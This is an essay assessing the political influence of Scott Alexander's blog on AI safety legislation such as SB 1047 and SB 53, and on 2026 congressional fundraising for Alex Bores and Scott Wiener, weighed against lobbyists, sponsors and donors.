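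In September, the decision on SB 1047 was Newsom's. Alexander told readers of his open thread that Newsom was considering a veto, and linked to instructions for contacting him. Some readers probably did, though nobody knows how many, and Newsom still vetoed the bill.

The blog more plausibly influenced the amendments of 5 June. A month earlier, Alexander had complained that the original developer might be held responsible for what others did to its model, and he had admitted that the shutdown rule was a little ambiguous. Legislators changed both provisions in the amendments. The magazine *Asterisk* had also asked Wiener's office what the shutdown rule meant, which may have alerted his staff to the problem.

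But many other people had made the same complaints, and Wiener explained the changes differently. He said that hardly anyone talked about the bill for its first three months, until a few large Twitter accounts that favoured faster AI development "had a meltdown about it", and that he made major amendments after hearing from critics, particularly open-source developers. Alexander's explainer was partly a reply to the claims going around on Twitter. So the opponents' posts are more likely than Alexander's to have changed the text of SB 1047.

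About six months before introducing the bill, Wiener published an outline and texted the link to venture capitalists and other people in technology, but he got very little response. He later sent drafts to several people who ended up opposing the bill, and some of them told him it looked reasonable. Legislators may pay less attention to a calm explanation of a bill than to a large number of angry people, even if the explanation is more accurate.

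Stronger evidence for Alexander would be an amendment that only he had asked for, or a note from legislative staff that cited him.

### Did other people take over his terms and arguments?

The organisers of the EA Forum's debate on pausing AI chose Alexander to summarise it, which shows that they trusted him to explain a complicated argument to a larger audience. The debaters had already published their essays, so this isn't evidence that he changed the argument. He also took much of his summary's substance from them, including most of what he wrote about the regulatory pause and part of what he wrote about the surgical one.

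The terms "surgical pause" and "regulatory pause" count as the blog's influence only if later writers used them in Alexander's sense and got them from him rather than from the debate. Some may well have done so, in conversation or in documents that few people read. But other terms are also in use. *Deconfusing Pauses* divides the options differently, companies write responsible scaling policies, and Dario Amodei called for the industry to "pace" itself. The laws that California and New York passed don't pause anything, so neither of Alexander's terms applies to them.

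The spread of his arguments is easier to trace than the spread of his terms, most clearly with his 2022 post on slowing AI. By March 2023, so many people were citing him as an authority against a slowdown that he asked them to stop. The post changed how people argued, but in the opposite way from what he wanted.

Other posts drew replies from fellow bloggers. Rohit Krishnan wrote a long response to the one about China. Soon after Alexander published "Every Debate On Pausing AI", Zvi Mowshowitz published *AI #161 Part 2*, subtitled "Every Debate on AI", in which he complained that such debates hardly ever change, especially once somebody says "pause". The subtitle looks like a nod to Alexander's title. It also suggests that much of the discussion takes place among a few people who read each other.

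Opponents of SB 1047 spread their arguments much further. Members of Congress wrote a letter citing Fei-Fei Li's article about the bill's supposed threat to open source, and Nancy Pelosi cited Li in her statement against the bill. The documentary maker traced the talking points from letter to letter and concluded that they started with Andreessen Horowitz's lobbying. Readers can check this chain because each person put the claim in writing and some named their source.

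Alexander's explainer may have had influence through a similar chain. The only change of mind it records is his own, but journalists or legislative aides could have used it to understand the bill without mentioning it, as people often do with a clear summary. Even so, his influence would be hard to separate from Mowshowitz's, because he relied so heavily on Mowshowitz's reading.

### Who else was working on the bill?

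There is much stronger evidence of other people's influence. The Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047 and helped to write it. According to The Nation (2024), Wiener, the bill's author, was positive about the "bulk" of the changes that Anthropic proposed, though he was reluctant to give up pre-disaster enforcement. Readers can compare Anthropic's written request and Wiener's reply with the later text of the bill.

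The opposition was also well organised. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* reported that Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator had each collected signatures from over a hundred start-ups for a letter opposing the bill. The blogger Dean Ball attacked the bill soon after Wiener introduced it. His 2024 posts on Hyperdimensional also include one on the August amendments and one on what should come after SB 1047, so he kept working on the subject for most of the year.

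| Who | What they did | Evidence that it affected the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Co-sponsored the bill and helped to write it | Strong |
| Anthropic | Sent detailed amendments | Strong, because Wiener discussed them and accepted many |
| Open-source developers and critics on Twitter | Objected to the early text | Strong, because Wiener said he amended it in response |
| Andreessen Horowitz and other investors | Lobbied and organised letters | Plausible for the veto, but Newsom gave other reasons |
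| Mowshowitz | Analysed the bill at length | He persuaded Alexander, and perhaps many others |
| Alexander | Wrote at least five posts that mentioned it | Plausible at most |

The people near the top of the table had a formal role or would have had to obey the law. Alexander had neither, and his attention was elsewhere most of the time. Astral Codex Ten ended 2024 with posts on prisons, taste and AI art as well as AI safety. In the first three and a half months of 2026, only two of roughly seventy posts had titles about pausing AI, as Astral Codex Ten's later list shows. (Many of the seventy were open threads, where he might mention anything.)

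The source of SB 53 is even clearer, because Senator Scott Wiener's office credited Newsom's group of experts. If the blog influenced SB 53, it did so indirectly, by helping to keep up the pressure that made Newsom appoint the group and later sign a bill. Alexander's post about the fight can't have been a reason for the appointment, because it came out after Newsom had announced the group.

### Did readers give money?

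Alexander's most direct attempt to affect an election was *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds*, published on 20 October 2025. The title comes from an older post in which he asked why Americans spent $12 billion on almonds in 2018 but only $5 billion on that year's election. If so little is spent on politics, a few billionaires could distort all of it.

Alexander thought this had now happened. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on advertisements but can't give any to candidates. In 2024, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC raised $260 million and spent $10 million of it attacking Katie Porter, a critic of the industry who was running for the Senate. She came third in the primary. Alexander admitted that nobody could prove she would otherwise have won, but other politicians seemed to take the attacks as a warning.

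Alexander expected the AI industry to copy this with Leading the Future, a new super PAC funded by Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. He put its starting money at $200 million and expected that its advertisements would probably not mention AI.

Alexander's answer was "hard money", which donors give directly to a candidate. The law limits it to $7,000 per donor, half for the primary and half for the general election, so one billionaire can't supply much of it. But a thousand effective altruists who each gave the maximum would raise $7 million, which he thought was about as much as any group could raise. He asked readers to email the organisers of this effort and to donate to Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who had announced that day that he was running for Congress in Manhattan. He also asked them to support Wiener once he entered a race in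 San Francisco, which Wiener did two days later.

Bores raised $1.2 million on his first day, which broke fundraising records. About 170 people giving the maximum could have supplied all of it. That is less than 1% of the roughly 20,000 unpaid subscribers the blog had been gaining each year, so Alexander's readers could easily have supplied a large part of the money.

But other people were asking for donations at the same time. Eric Neyman posted a longer appeal on LessWrong that same day, *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025), and asked readers to hurry because a big first-day total helps a candidate win endorsements. Two days later he published a similar appeal, *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener*. Many people read both sites. Scene Wiki's page *A16Z* reproduces Alexander's comment on the $1.2 million. He had heard that it came from effective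 altruists worried about AI safety, but said others credited AIPAC and the Israel lobby. Federal records list a donor's name, employer and amount, but not which appeal, if any, the donor had read.

Suppose Alexander's readers gave a quarter of the total, or $300,000, and wouldn't have given it otherwise. In October, Neyman estimated that $85,000 would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. At that rate, the readers would have added about three and a half points. In his April 2026 *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, Neyman estimated that a $3,500 donation would bring in about five votes and raise the chance by a little over 0.01 points. At that rate, $300,000 would add about one point. The October figure is more relevant because early money also helped Bores look like a serious candidate. Both figures are guesses, though, and each extra dollar helps less than the one before.

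In the same update, Neyman put Bores's chances at 30%, up from 20% in October. He thought the super PAC Leading the Future had accidentally helped Bores, a little-known state legislator, because its attacks had brought him a lot of friendly national coverage. But he had also heard from people in Washington that members of Congress were being told to avoid AI safety for fear of similar attacks.

Bores lost the primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, whom most of the local party establishment supported. Lasher then promised to pursue the same rules for AI. By the primary, outside spending had far exceeded what Bores raised on his first day. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reported that super PACs favouring AI safety had spent $19 million to support Bores and that Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him. Neyman had expected other members of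 Congress to become somewhat bolder about AI safety if Bores won, because Leading the Future would look weaker.

The other candidate, Scott Wiener, won. His opponent, Connie Chan, conceded in November despite Pelosi's endorsement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026). Wiener was already one of the best-known politicians in the city, with a long record on housing and gay rights, so it is hard to argue that the blog's readers decided the race.

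They may still have been part of a larger pattern of giving. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* analyzed federal records and found that Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026. The top two recipients were Bores, with $186,000, and Wiener, with more than $110,000. The average was over $12,500 per donor, so there were about seventy donors. OpenAI employees had given about $300,000 more. Employees of these two companies alone had therefore given about a sixth of the $7 million that Alexander had imagined. Mission Local later reported that 34 Anthropic employees had given Wiener $200,000 and 17 OpenAI employees had given him $93,000.

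These are the kind of donors Alexander had described, well paid and very committed, and many gave the legal maximum. But people who work on AI safety at Anthropic have their own reasons to support legislators who write safety laws. The article in Transformer pointed to discussions on LessWrong and did not mention Astral Codex Ten.

Alexander can get readers to act. In *Open Thread 406*, he thanked them for signing a letter about research money at the National Institutes of Health, though the official in charge had apparently decided to spend the money as they hoped before the letter could make a difference. His readers also have local groups that meet in person. A commenter on Neyman's update suggested looking for volunteers in the New York group, and Alexander (2026), in *Open Thread 434*, offered to publicise any voter guides the groups wrote for the primaries. A few hundred votes can matter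 in a primary, but it is unknown whether the guides changed any.

### Was there a network behind the bill?

Some critics of SB 1047 thought that the bill came from a small, well-funded network of effective altruists and rationalists. Ball, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, made this case shortly before the legislature's final votes. He wrote that:

- the Center for AI Safety had drafted the bill "in all but name", after receiving nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism
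- Open Philanthropy had also given about $5 million to the movement to build more housing, including $500,000 to a group that sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills
- people worried about AI had created so many nonprofits and publications of their own that they mostly heard from each other
- legislators turned to these groups after ChatGPT came out because no one else had shown up

The first point is the strongest, since the money is a fact and the center openly sponsored the bill. But sponsors in California often help write bills, so this is less sinister than Ball made it sound. The housing grants are weak evidence because Wiener has worked on housing for years, and a donation to a housing group doesn't explain why he would take up AI.

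Ball's last point is a simpler explanation than a conspiracy. If only one group of experts offers to help, a legislator will probably hear mostly from that group. Wiener denied that he had listened to only one side, and his texts to investors and his amendments support his denial. This evidence doesn't fully refute Ball's point, because Anthropic, whose changes Wiener mostly accepted, also has close ties to effective altruism.

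To prove the stronger claim, that the network controlled Wiener, critics would have to show that he took positions he would have rejected on his own. Drafts or emails from early 2023 might show this. Critics would need further evidence to show that the blog was involved. Ball, who was looking for the forces behind the bill and was clearly hostile to them, didn't mention Alexander or Astral Codex Ten.

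The critics could make a better case that the blog had a slower influence, through its readers. Slate Star Codex had been one of the main gathering places for rationalists since 2013. If some readers went to work at AI labs because of what they read there, and some of those people later asked Wiener to think about safety, then the blog helped to cause SB 1047 years before Alexander wrote about it. This might be the blog's largest effect on any of these fights, but it's also the hardest to prove, because the same people were probably reading Yudkowsky and Bostrom and talking to each other.

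By 2026 the network had become easier to see, and so had its opponents. Fortune (2026) quoted Josh Vlasto, one of the leaders of Leading the Future, who accused Anthropic, its investors and groups they funded of spending millions to send Bores to Congress. The super PAC spending that Rogelberg reported largely bears out the claim about money. It also shows that the safety movement now had much richer backers than a blogger's subscribers. (Transformer, which reported on the donations from employees, gets most of its own funding from Open Philanthropy under its new name, Coefficient Giving.)

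Others might say that Alexander mainly informed people who already agreed with him. Many of his readers had worried about AI for years, and the appeals for Bores went to people who knew what the RAISE Act was or could quickly find out. But plenty of commenters under his SB 1047 posts opposed the bill, and one reader unsubscribed over the post about the veto. Alexander also wrote the explainer for people who shared his original distrust of the California legislature, and some of them may have changed their minds as he did.

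Anyone who believes that Alexander only reached people who already agreed with him would need to show that readers held the same views before and after a post. Alexander surveys his readers every year, so he could ask them what they thought of a bill and whether the blog had changed their opinion. Their answers would provide some evidence, though people aren't very good at remembering why they believe something.

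Such a survey would still miss part of the effect, because Alexander's request for donations to Bores could work without changing anyone's opinion of AI. It only had to persuade people who already agreed with him to donate up to $7,000 that day instead of doing nothing. A campaign could measure this fairly easily by giving the blog its own donation link and asking the donors who used it whether they had seen another appeal first.
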